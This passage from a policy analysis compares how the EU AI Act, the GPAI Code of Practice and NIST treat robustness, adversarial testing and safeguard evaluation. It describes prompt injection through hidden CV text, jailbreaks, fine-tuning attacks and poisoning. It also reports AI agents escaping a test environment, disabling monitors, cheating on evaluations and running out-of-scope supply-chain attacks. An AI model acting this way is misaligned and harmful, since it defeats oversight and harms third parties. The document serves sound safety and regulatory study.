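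Robustness is much further behind. In February 2026, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both robustness and accuracy and was about to go to the Commission for review before enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July the committee had given that number to a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards body, listed no robustness standard among the committee's main projects. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN, gave 4 August as the start date for a new project on robustness alone, prEN 18229-5, and for a separate project on accuracy. Later that month, neither project's entry listed a draft.

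The old number, prEN 18229-2, still causes confusion. DIN lists it as "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft dated January 2027, but the description under that title is of a standard on transparency. The title is probably out of date. AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, has a non-binding guide to robustness for use until the standards are ready, but the guide also refers readers to prEN 18229-2.

A robustness standard could still be ready by December 2027. The committee's draft on quality management failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, but the finished standard was published by July. CEN and CENELEC (2025) also adopted a temporary procedure under which an AI standard that passes enquiry can skip the final vote, leaving the comments for the next edition. If they use this procedure for the robustness standard, providers will get it sooner, but the first edition may contain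 faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

No draft of the robustness standard is public yet, so nobody outside the committee can tell how it will treat generative models. Two international projects may help. ETUC reported that ISO/IEC had approved one on evaluating large language models, and Portail Qualité lists another on the risks of generative systems. Neither would give a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 15 unless the EU adopted it as a harmonised standard.

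### A hiring tool built on a language model

A company might sell a tool that ranks job applicants by sending each CV to another company's general-purpose language model with instructions to score it from 0 to 100. The employer then interviews the top ten. The tool is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so the seller must meet Article 15. The seller assesses its own compliance, because the Act does not require an outside assessor for hiring systems.

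The company that built the language model must document it under Article 53 and, if the model is in the upper tier, also meet Article 55, but it does not become responsible for the tool. The employer has lighter duties as a user, unless it sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants. Under Article 25, this change of purpose makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system.

The tool's provider can do a lot of testing itself. It can score the same CV twenty times, change the layout, add typing errors or translate it, and see whether the ranking changes. It can also hide an instruction in white text to give the candidate full marks. If it does this with 1,000 CVs and 20 wrongly reach the shortlist, the failure rate is 2%. If 25 applicants for one job then try the same trick independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. A cleverer instruction could succeed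 more often. Article 15 does not settle whether this is an appropriate level of robustness.

Other evidence has to come from the model's provider. A poisoned model might behave normally until a CV contains a particular phrase, and a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to find it. The tool's provider therefore needs to know how the model's provider screened the training data and which attacks it tried. The tool's provider also needs notice of changes to the model, since a new version can make all its earlier tests out of date.

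Article 53 requires the model's provider to give companies that build on the model at least the information listed in Annex XII. The list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters, accepted formats and technical means of integration, as well as the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. It does not include results of robustness tests. For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires a description of adversarial testing, but the provider has to give it only to the AI Office and national authorities, on request.

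| What the tool's provider needs | What it can find out alone | What Annex XII guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability of scores when a CV's wording or layout changes | Most of it, by testing the tool | No test results |
| How often hidden instructions succeed | The rate for attacks it can devise | No test results |
| Whether someone poisoned the training data | Very little | Type, origin and curation of the data |
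| Whether the model has changed | Some changes, by repeating its tests | Release date, in documentation the provider must keep current |

The provider of an open-weight model below the upper tier may not have to supply even this documentation, because Article 53 exempts many free and open-source models. But the tool's provider can inspect and test such a model directly.

### Who must show that the model resists manipulation

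Neither Article 15 nor Article 55 makes clear who must measure how vulnerable a model is to hidden instructions in ordinary work, such as reading CVs, and pass on the results. Article 15 makes the provider of a hiring tool answerable if an applicant manipulates the ranking, but the weakness is in a model that the provider did not train and often cannot inspect. Article 55 requires the company that can inspect the model to do adversarial testing, but only for systemic risks, and one manipulated shortlist is not a systemic risk. A weakness shared by hundreds of hiring tools might be one, since the Act's definition includes effects on fundamental rights that spread through the value chain. Even so, hiring is not among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

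Articles 53 and 25 close the gap if they cover test results as well as general documentation. Article 53 requires a model's provider to give companies building on the model enough information to understand its limitations and "to comply with their obligations" under the Act. Annex XII expressly sets only the minimum information, so if the provider of a hiring tool cannot meet Article 15 without results on prompt injection, the model's provider must supply them. Article 25(4) goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help needed for full compliance. Its exception for free and open-source components expressly excludes general-purpose models, which suggests that the legislators regarded a model's developer as one of those suppliers.

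This reading fits the text well, and the Code's Transparency chapter supports it. Signatories to that chapter promise to answer, normally within 14 days, requests for information that companies need to comply with the Act. But the protection for trade secrets in Article 53 gives a model's provider a reason to withhold detailed results. The provider could also exclude hiring in its acceptable-use policy and argue that it owes hiring tools no special evidence. The Omnibus postponed Article 25, so the duty to make a written agreement does not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Even then, a small company may have to accept a large developer's standard terms or use another model.

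Supervision is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. According to the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office generally supervises a system when the same corporate group built both the system and its model. If a hiring tool was built outside the model provider's group, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. Under the 2024 text of Article 75, a national authority that cannot get the information about the model it needs to finish an investigation can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The authority might then obtain test results that the tool's provider had requested but never received, but employers would already be using the tool by then.

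## Robustness of safeguards under attack

Article 15 of the EU AI Act concerns how well a high-risk system does its job. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's concern is safeguard robustness, the degree to which a safeguard withstands attempts to defeat it. Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories' safety mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

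### What Measure 5.1 covers

The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so a mitigation that is not sufficiently robust is not appropriate, however well it works with ordinary users. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of plainly worded questions about nerve agents but only 20% of the same questions in Zulu. It is effective against people who ask directly but not robust, because anyone with a translation program can get past it. Appendix 3.3 of the Code similarly requires Signatories to consider both whether their mitigations work as planned and whether anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them.

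Measure 5.1 also requires signatories to take into account how they release and distribute the model. If a company runs a model on its own servers, an attacker can usually reach it only through a chat window or a programming interface, and the company can add filters and ban accounts. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filters and fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Refusal training that is robust enough for a hosted model might therefore be useless once the weights are published.

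Under the Code's second recital, signatories should consider the systems that may foreseeably include their model, partly because a system's design can affect how well the safeguards work. For example, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests in a chat window might fail to do so once another company connects it to a web browser, where it can read hostile instructions.

The attacker can be the model itself. Measure 5.1's examples of mitigations include defences against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards, and the glossary counts AI models among possible "insider threats". A coding agent that switches off the program monitoring it has defeated a safeguard, even though nobody wrote a jailbreak. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 also got past a barrier meant to contain them. The only attacks Measure 5.1 names are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks,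 but these are examples, so its wording leaves room for attacks by the model.

### What NIST calls robust

Two of the Profile's suggested actions resemble Measure 5.1. In one of them, GV-1.2-002, NIST suggests policies for having internal and external evaluators assess a model's risky capabilities and the "robustness of safety measures" before release and regularly afterwards. NIST links this action to information security and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it was probably concerned with misuse.

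The other action, MG-1.3-002, is to monitor "the robustness and effectiveness of risk controls and mitigation plans". The suggested methods include red-teaming, field tests and user feedback, and the only risk NIST links to the action is human-AI configuration. The action seems to also cover controls that fail without an attacker. For example, a hospital might require a nurse to check every summary a model writes, but after a few months of good summaries, the nurses might start to approve them unread.

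Elsewhere in the Profile, NIST uses "robust" and "robustness" for several other things:

| What NIST calls robust | What the word seems to mean there |
| --- | --- |
| Models | They still handle unusual cases. "Model collapse", which can follow from training on too much AI-generated data, threatens this. |
| Benchmarks | Their results can be trusted. Wrong answers in the answer key undermine this. |
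| Evaluations | They are thorough enough for the risk. |
| Watermarks | They are durable. |

NIST explains "robustness" only for watermarks. It planned a glossary for generative AI but postponed its publication. The Code's glossary has no entry for the term.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the parent of the Generative AI Profile, uses an ISO/IEC definition of robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". It treats robustness as another name for generalizability and lists it under "valid and reliable". Under the framework, a robust system should also limit harm to people in settings its developers did not expect. The framework covers attacks mostly under a separate heading, "secure and resilient".

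The Profile follows this division only in part. MS-2.7-007 suggests red-teaming to assess "resilience" against prompt injection, data poisoning and similar attacks, and MS-2.6-007 suggests regular checks for ways to circumvent safety measures. Neither action uses the word "robustness", so a company that searches the Profile for it will miss some of the most relevant actions.

The 2023 definition can be stretched to cover safeguards. If the system is a filter, its performance is the share of harmful requests it blocks, and the circumstances include attacks. But "a variety of circumstances" suggests average performance, which can hide the weakness that an attacker will use. If a filter blocks all but one phrasing in a thousand, someone who finds that phrasing can use it every time and post it online.

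### Checks after fine-tuning

The Profile and the Code both cover fine-tuning, but they focus on different people. In MS-2.7-008, NIST suggests that organisations verify that fine-tuning "does not compromise safety and security controls". For example, a law firm might fine-tune an open model on its old contracts and test it with the same harmful requests before and after, to see whether the fine-tuning has accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

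MS-2.6-003 is less useful. It suggests re-evaluating the safety features of a fine-tuned model "when the negative risk exceeds organizational risk tolerance", but an organisation would need to test the model to know whether the risk had exceeded its tolerance. MS-2.7-008 has no such condition, and neither does MG-3.1-003, which suggests reassessing a model's risks after fine-tuning. Those two are better suited to catching accidental damage.

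A fine-tuning attack, in the Code's sense, is deliberate. The attacker trains the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing, and will not test whether the safeguards still work or restore them. The model's original developer therefore has to judge in advance how easily someone else could remove them. The Code also lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk, so this weakness matters when signatories identify a model's risks as well as when they choose mitigations.

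### How safeguard robustness differs from perturbation robustness

Perturbation robustness requires the output to stay the same when the input changes slightly. A safeguard only has to prevent harmful output, so the model can refuse briefly, refuse at length or answer the harmless part of a question. Sometimes a small change in the input has to change the output. For example, a list is a helpful answer when a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, but the model should no longer give it if the user adds that they want to poison a flatmate.

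The attacker also has far more freedom under Measure 5.1 than under the formal definition, which allows only changes within a limit ε. Measure 5.1 has no such limit and covers attacks that alter the model itself. Researchers have not agreed on a limit either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents JailbreakBench, a public benchmark for attacks and defences, as a "version 0" of a common standard. Because the field is so young, the benchmark does not restrict entries to particular threat models (descriptions of what an attacker knows and can do). This keeps it open to new kinds of attack but makes success rates harder to compare, because an attacker who can read the model's weights has a much easier task than one who can only type into a chat window.

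A certified guarantee covers every change within the limit, whereas evidence about a safeguard usually covers only the attacks that someone tried. If T is the set of attacks in a test, the best possible result is that

for every a in T, f_a(x_a) is not harmful.

Here x_a is the prompt that attack a produces, and f_a is the model after the attack, which is the original model f in a jailbreak and the retrained model in a fine-tuning attack. The formula resembles the definition of perturbation robustness, but T is a finite list of attacks that the tester chose, and an attack outside the list may succeed.

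Safeguards that resist attack in one area of misuse may be weaker in another. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested frontier models with widely accessible jailbreaks in two areas, offensive hacking and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Some systems resisted every family of jailbreak tested, while others had many weaknesses. The results differed substantially between developers and between the two areas. A claim that a model's safeguards are robust can therefore be misleading if it does not specify the area of misuse.

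Results can also change when the attacks stay the same. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) used established sets of harmful requests and existing attacks, and found that resistance to jailbreaks varied with the model's operational state, broadly the conditions under which it runs. A provider that tests under one set of conditions and deploys under another could overestimate how well its safeguards work.

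The two kinds of robustness overlap when a jailbreak only adds a short string of gibberish to a harmful request, because a filter that still flags the request has a little of both.

### Two models that separate the concepts

A model that gave the same working instructions for making a nerve agent however the user phrased the question would have perturbation robustness on that question, because its output is stable. It might meet NIST's 2023 definition if performance means answering correctly, but probably not if the definition also requires the system to limit harm. It would fail Measure 5.1, because it has no working safeguard that could withstand an attack.

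Some measures of safeguard robustness could miss this failure. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, uses a measure called the Resilience Gap. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes it as part of a paired method for measuring robustness to jailbreaks, in which the tester compares a system's responses with and without the attack. A system that responded safely to 95% of harmful requests normally and 70% under attack would drop by 25 percentage points. A system that went from 60% to 58% would drop by only 2 points, but it would be less safe in both cases. The model that always explains the nerve agent would have no drop. The drop is therefore informative only alongside the scores themselves.

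A model could refuse every dangerous request in a long and varied test but still make mistakes after typing errors. For example, it might correctly answer 408 when asked "What is 17 × 24?" but answer 398 when asked "Waht is 17 × 24?" The typing error does not change the question, so the model lacks perturbation robustness and falls short of NIST's 2023 definition. Its safeguards may well satisfy Measure 5.1, however, because that measure does not concern arithmetic.

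If a company used this model to add up applicants' years of experience, the mistakes could put the resulting tool in breach of Article 15. The model's provider could still have met its own duties under Article 55.

### Security of the weights

Safeguard robustness is also distinct from cybersecurity. Article 55(1)(d) requires a provider to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and Commitment 6 of the Code adds detail on unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft. A provider can secure its weights well and still have a model that customers can jailbreak through an ordinary account.

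Strong security helps keep a hosted model's safeguards in place, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its filters and fine-tune away its refusals. But Commitment 6, on security, stops applying once the provider publishes the weights, and it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Measure 5.1, on safeguards, has neither exception, so it still applies to published models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove.

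Commitment 6 is also much clearer about the attacker. Signatories must decide which attackers their security should stop, and these must include "non-state external threats". The glossary compares such a group to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have the infrastructure for major attacks but no access to the company. Measure 5.1 has no equivalent description of a jailbreaker. A stated limit on skill, time and money could help specify which attacks a safeguard should withstand, as ε does in the formal definition. A provider could then claim, for example, that a skilled amateur working for 100 hours would probably fail to bypass the safeguard.

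### Everyday reliability

Everyday reliability means that a system does its ordinary work correctly and consistently. The Profile covers it separately under MEASURE 2.5, a heading taken from the parent framework. Under it, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is "valid and reliable" and document how far its performance holds beyond the conditions in which it was developed.

The suggested actions are weaker than the heading. NIST lists six:

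- avoid drawing general conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests
- document how far human expertise improved the system
- check the sources and citations in its output
- record features that make it seem human
- verify the origin of training and test data, and that any data for fine-tuning or retrieval is well grounded
- regularly review safety and security guardrails, especially in new circumstances

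None of these six measures involves asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers. A company could do all six and still miss the error that appears when "What" is misspelled as "Waht". The last measure concerns safeguards, even though the section is about reliability.

NIST addresses the problem more directly in an appendix, warning that jailbreak tests may not systematically assess validity or reliability, and that a good result on an exam designed for humans does not guarantee either. It also expects sensitivity to prompt wording to widen the gap between benchmark results and real use. The model with the typing problem is a simple example, since its arithmetic can't be judged from its refusals.

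Reliability has a much smaller role in the Code. "Lack of performance reliability" is one of ten model tendencies, alongside discriminatory bias and a tendency to produce false information, that signatories treat as possible sources of systemic risk. If unreliability could lead to large-scale harm, the signatory has to analyse that risk and, if necessary, reduce it. Otherwise, the Code does not require the signatory to make the model more reliable.

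This is a reasonable consequence of the AI Act, which limits systemic risk to risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Bad arithmetic is not specific to those models, and older ones were usually worse at it. Still, people rely on capable models for more important work, so the same error can do more damage. Many products may also depend on one model. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists "correlated robustness failures" among the factors that can make harm severe or catastrophic. If 5,000 companies use the same model to read invoices and an update makes it misread dates, they could all start paying the wrong bills on the same day. A signatory could identify this as a systemic risk, but it is not one of the four that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

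### Whether policy moved away from guarantees

The newer documents mostly do not demand mathematical guarantees, but the earlier standards mostly did not either, and the newer documents have not generally replaced them. These differences therefore do not establish that policy has retreated.

Research on image classifiers aimed for guarantees of robustness, but the earlier standards did not require them. The first two parts of the ISO/IEC 24029 series described methods without setting a minimum certified radius or requiring a network to pass a proof, and the draft of Part 3 lets the developer set the threshold. NIST's 2023 framework did not require proof either.

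The newer documents did not take away any expectation that developers of large language models could have met before 2024. A defender of the account could argue that a standard can shape expectations without setting a pass mark. After ISO/IEC explained how to prove properties of a neural network, an engineer who had not tried might have had to explain why. Nothing comparable exists for jailbreaks, so that expectation may have weakened. But the methods in Part 2 were never practical for large language models.

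The newer documents do not require guarantees of robustness. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, and the Code lists quantitative guarantees only as one optional mitigation. The Profile has no suggested action on proving that a safeguard holds, but it does suggest a method with a provable guarantee for protecting privacy. That method, differential privacy (MS-2.2-004), adds random noise to a computation so that one person's data can change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. Because NIST suggested a provable guarantee where a usable method existed, the lack of one for safeguards looks more like a gap in the science than a change of principle.

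The newer documents have not replaced the older ones. NIST wrote the Profile as a companion to its 2023 framework, and the Profile explicitly keeps the framework's actions in use for generative AI. Barrett and colleagues likewise designed their guidance for general-purpose models to be used alongside that framework or a related ISO/IEC standard. The Code's fourth recital lets signatories rely on international standards where those standards cover the Code's provisions. ISO and IEC were still working on their robustness series in 2026.

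The AI Act also contains both approaches, in Articles 15 and 55, but applies them to different products. Recital 27 combines the two, including under technical robustness both coping with problems and resisting people who try to alter a system for unlawful use.

The change looks larger than it is because the rules take effect at different times. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2026, while Article 15 will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act's enforceable rules on robustness are mostly about safeguards. A further delay to Article 15 would strengthen the claim of replacement in practice, though both articles would remain law.

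For general-purpose models, the newer documents now use "robustness" mostly to describe safeguards, and they rely on tests instead of proofs. Ordinary errors receive less attention as a result. In the EU, a model that fails after a typing error may not breach any robustness requirement until someone uses it in a high-risk system. Companies that buy models also need to know what a provider means by the word. Under the Code, a provider can reasonably call its safeguards robust if they have withstood a thorough set of attacks. An engineer who knows the ISO/IEC series might instead take the word to mean that the model's answers stay the same when the input changes slightly, which the provider may never have tested.

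## Adversarial testing and what its results show

If a provider calls its safeguards robust because they have withstood attacks, the strength of that claim depends on how capable the attackers were. The Profile, the AI Act and the Code all call for adversarial testing. Only the Code goes into detail about how skilled the testers should be, what access they need and when outsiders should take part.

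### What NIST suggests

Several of the NIST Profile's suggested actions cover adversarial testing. Under MP-2.3-005, an organisation plans regular adversarial testing to identify vulnerabilities and possible misuse. Under MS-4.2-001, it tests "at a regular cadence", which includes trying to fool provenance techniques such as watermarks. MS-2.6-007 comes closest to addressing safeguard robustness, because it includes regular checks for circumvention. None of the three specifies an interval, so a company can claim to follow them whether it tests weekly or yearly.

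MS-2.7-007 suggests red-teaming against three groups of attacks:

- abuse of the system to attack others, such as writing malicious code or more convincing phishing emails
- attacks specific to generative AI, such as prompt injection
- attacks on machine learning in general, including adversarial examples, data poisoning, membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data), model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) and sponge examples (inputs that waste computing power)

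No single test covers all of these. A red team with a chat window can look for prompt injection in an afternoon, but it would probably miss data poisoning, because the attacker tampers with the data before training finishes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied poisoning in 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. AISI said the work suggested that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. A company that reports red-teaming its system under MS-2.7-007 therefore needs to specify which attacks it tried.

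Appendix A of the NIST profile describes red-teaming as an evolving practice, which testers often carry out with developers in a controlled environment. It says teams can include members of the public, who bring varied experience and work better in large groups, or specialists in a field such as medicine or cybersecurity. Where specialists are scarce, they can check or improve prompts that members of the public write. A generative model can also generate some of the attacks, which can cost less than using people alone. People and models may be good at finding different harms.

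NIST warns that the quality of red-teaming results depends on the team's background and expertise, and says organisations should analyse the results further before using them in decisions. In action MS-1.3-003, it suggests checking that the testers were not directly involved in developing the model they are testing. The appendix does not specify how long a red team should work or how much access it should have.

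### Article 55 and recital 114

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act is binding but much shorter. It requires providers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". There are few settled protocols for testing safeguards, so providers have to work out the state of the art themselves or rely on the Code.

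Recital 114 adds that providers should carry out the necessary evaluations, especially before a model first goes on the market. It allows for internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". A recital helps courts interpret the law but creates no duty of its own. On the Act's wording alone, a provider could probably leave all the testing to its own employees.

### What the Code requires

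Measure 3.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires state-of-the-art evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. Propensities are what the model tends to do, and affordances are circumstances that extend what it can do, such as access to tools. The evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of questions. The measure's example methods include red-teaming, benchmarks, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

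Appendix 3 sets out how to conduct these evaluations for the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before release and repeat after certain later changes. Between full assessments, the signatory runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, which do not have to meet the appendix's standards.

Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test, which requires large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Results from a fixed set of 10,000 harmful prompts are easy to reproduce but may have poor external validity, because real attackers are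 not limited to those prompts. Human red-teaming can reflect real attacks better, but its results are harder to reproduce because a second team will try different attacks.

AISI has encountered both validity problems. In July 2026, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This threatens internal validity, because a model that finds the answer by a shortcut has not shown the skill being tested. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent inside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. This threatens external validity, because an agent that can tell where it is may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

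Appendix 3.2 of the Code covers model elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities so that tests do not understate them. Signatories can give the model more computing time, better tools or extra training. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. At a minimum, testers must be as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model in the relevant risk scenario, and they must test the model with tools and software that match what it will probably have in use.

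The first of these minimum standards comes close to specifying an attacker. If a risk scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, testing by a few employees who paste in prompts from the internet is not enough. But signatories write their own scenarios under Measure 2.2, so a signatory that considers only amateur attackers can limit its tests to them. Scenarios must be "appropriate", which restricts this, but the AI Office would have to challenge the signatory's choice.

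Appendix 3.3 requires the signatory to test its safety mitigations, including under fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. The breadth and depth of this testing depend on how much the case for release relies on the mitigations. Light testing of a model's filters is enough if the model could not help anyone build a weapon even without safeguards, but a filter needs a thorough attack if it is the only thing preventing such help. The signatory must also consider how likely the mitigations are to become more or less effective in future, because a good result from before release may not hold later.

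Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams need technical expertise and knowledge of the risk. Members can show this with a PhD, three years of relevant work or a widely used evaluation method they developed. Teams need adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, to its internal computations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This is often a "helpful-only" version, which tries to answer everything. Teams also need enough computing power, staff and engineering support, partly to check whether software bugs or refusals have made the model look less capable than it is.

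Evaluators also need time, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is about 160 working hours per person, which must cover designing, debugging, running and analysing the evaluation, leaving only part of it for the attack itself. Since the figure is an example, a signatory can justify less time for a simple, familiar test, and a new method may need more.

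### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

Appendix 3.5 goes further than recital 114 by requiring a signatory to have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to its own testing. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A firm that earned most of its income from the signatory would seem to fail this condition, although an ordinary fee probably does not amount to dependence. The signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without express permission. This restriction makes it harder to train the model to pass a particular test while leaving similar weaknesses in place.

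Under one of two exceptions, a signatory that cannot find qualified evaluators can go ahead without them if it started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The signatory must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and no known difference between the two models may materially increase the risk. This exception is sensible for a minor update. But the Code accepts as a reference any model that came onto the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided that the signatory knows the model well enough and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. An independent red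 team may never have tested that older model, so a signatory could release a similar one that no independent red team has tested either.

| | Profile | Article 55 and recital 114 | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When to test | Regularly, with no interval | In particular before first release | Before release and after certain changes |
| Skill of the testers | Expertise advised, no minimum | State of the art | At least that of the relevant misusers |
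| Tests of safeguards | Suggested | Not mentioned separately | Required, including under attack |
| Time for testing | Not stated | Not stated | 20 business days as an example |
| Outside testers | Suggested in proportion to the risk | Internal or external, as appropriate | Required, with two exceptions |

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

When a tester asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets nothing useful, the model may be unable to help, it may be able but not inclined to, or a safeguard may have stopped it. The Code treats these separately, as capabilities, propensities and the effectiveness of mitigations, but they are easy to confuse in a single test.

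Testers need the version of a model with the fewest safeguards as well as the one that customers will use, because a low score under attack may mostly reflect the model's lack of skill. For example, a model with its safeguards on might complete 4% of a set of dangerous tasks under attack. If it completes 80% with them off, the safeguards stopped 95% of what it could do. If it completes only 5% with them off, they stopped just a fifth, and a more capable successor with the same safeguards could be far more dangerous.

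AISI's December 2026 Zero Energy test measured capability. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, then gave each model the goal of taking control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

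Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The result therefore provides no evidence on whether a customer could get the public versions to do the same. It is also a limited measure of capability, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access to its internal systems than AISI had intended.

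The cost of the runs shows why elicitation matters. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run at $100, it would have recorded at least half of them as failures. In 2026, AISI found more generally that raising the usual limits on computing changed both the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress.

AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra measured the model's tendency to attack software outside the scope it was given. In a simulation, AISI gave the model a security test with a defined scope and recorded whether it went on to carry out supply-chain attacks outside that scope. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2%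 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

AISI had switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity. The 29.2% therefore measures how often the filters would have had an attack to stop, not how many they would have caught. If they caught 99% of these attacks, about 0.3% of runs would still end in one, and if they caught half, 14.6% would. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards failed, or that the public version attacks other people's software in 29.2% of security tests.

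The figure is an imperfect measure even of tendency. Completing an attack takes skill as well as inclination, so GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed. Counting attempts would better distinguish the two. The test's design may also have contributed to the attacks. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack, and an automated message left the decision to the model. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. But some attacks continued after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local parts of the environment were in scope.

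AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently outside it. In an earlier accident, during a 2026 cyber evaluation, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. The rates are not comparable, because the task and most of the models were different, but the accident shows that this kind of behaviour also occurs outside simulations.

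### What 3,000 failed attempts prove

For safeguards, the best result a tester can report is usually that no attack succeeded. Suppose that testers make 3,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that all 3,000 fail is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

A higher p makes 3,000 failures in a row less likely. The probability falls to 5% when

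p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001.

If the true success rate were above about 0.1%, the testers would see no successful attacks less than 5% of the time. They can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the same limit.

A success rate of 0.1% may sound low, but attackers can try many times. The probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which at a rate of 0.1% gives:

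| Attempts | Probability of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

If one in a thousand of a chatbot's million users tries once, that makes 1,000 attempts. The true success rate could be far below 0.1%, but the test has not shown that. The testers would need about three million attempts without a success to lower the upper limit to one in a million.

Testers also have to recognise when an attack succeeds. If they use a language model to judge the answers and it misses one harmful answer in five, 3,000 attempts with no detected success only put the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.125%.

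The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are in red-teaming. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 100 ideas with 30 small variations each, and the variations of an idea nearly always succeed or fail together, the test provides little more information than 100 independent attempts. The upper limit is then about 3%, thirty times higher than if all 3,000 attempts were independent.

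An attacker who adapts is a bigger problem. They read each refusal, work out what triggered it and change the next attempt, so the probability of success rises as they go. For example, suppose the first attempt has a 0.01% chance, the second 0.02%, the third 0.03% and so on. After 100 attempts, the attacker has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance had stayed at 0.01% per attempt, the overall chance would be about 1%. A test of 3,000 unrelated first attempts would probably find nothing wrong with this model, since each would have only a 0.01% chance of success.

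Attackers also share working jailbreaks. Once someone posts one, everyone who copies it may succeed nearly 100% of the time until the provider fixes the weakness. The average success rate over 3,000 earlier attempts can't predict how often these copied attacks will succeed.

Good red teams adapt too, so each team's attempts are not independent of one another, though separate teams may be. If ten comparable teams each spend 100 hours on a model without communicating, and all fail, the same formula puts the upper limit on a team's chance of success at about 26%. To bring it below 5%, the provider would need 59 such teams to fail. Human red-teaming at that scale is too expensive for every release, so claims about rare failures will usually rest on automated attempts, which may be less inventive.

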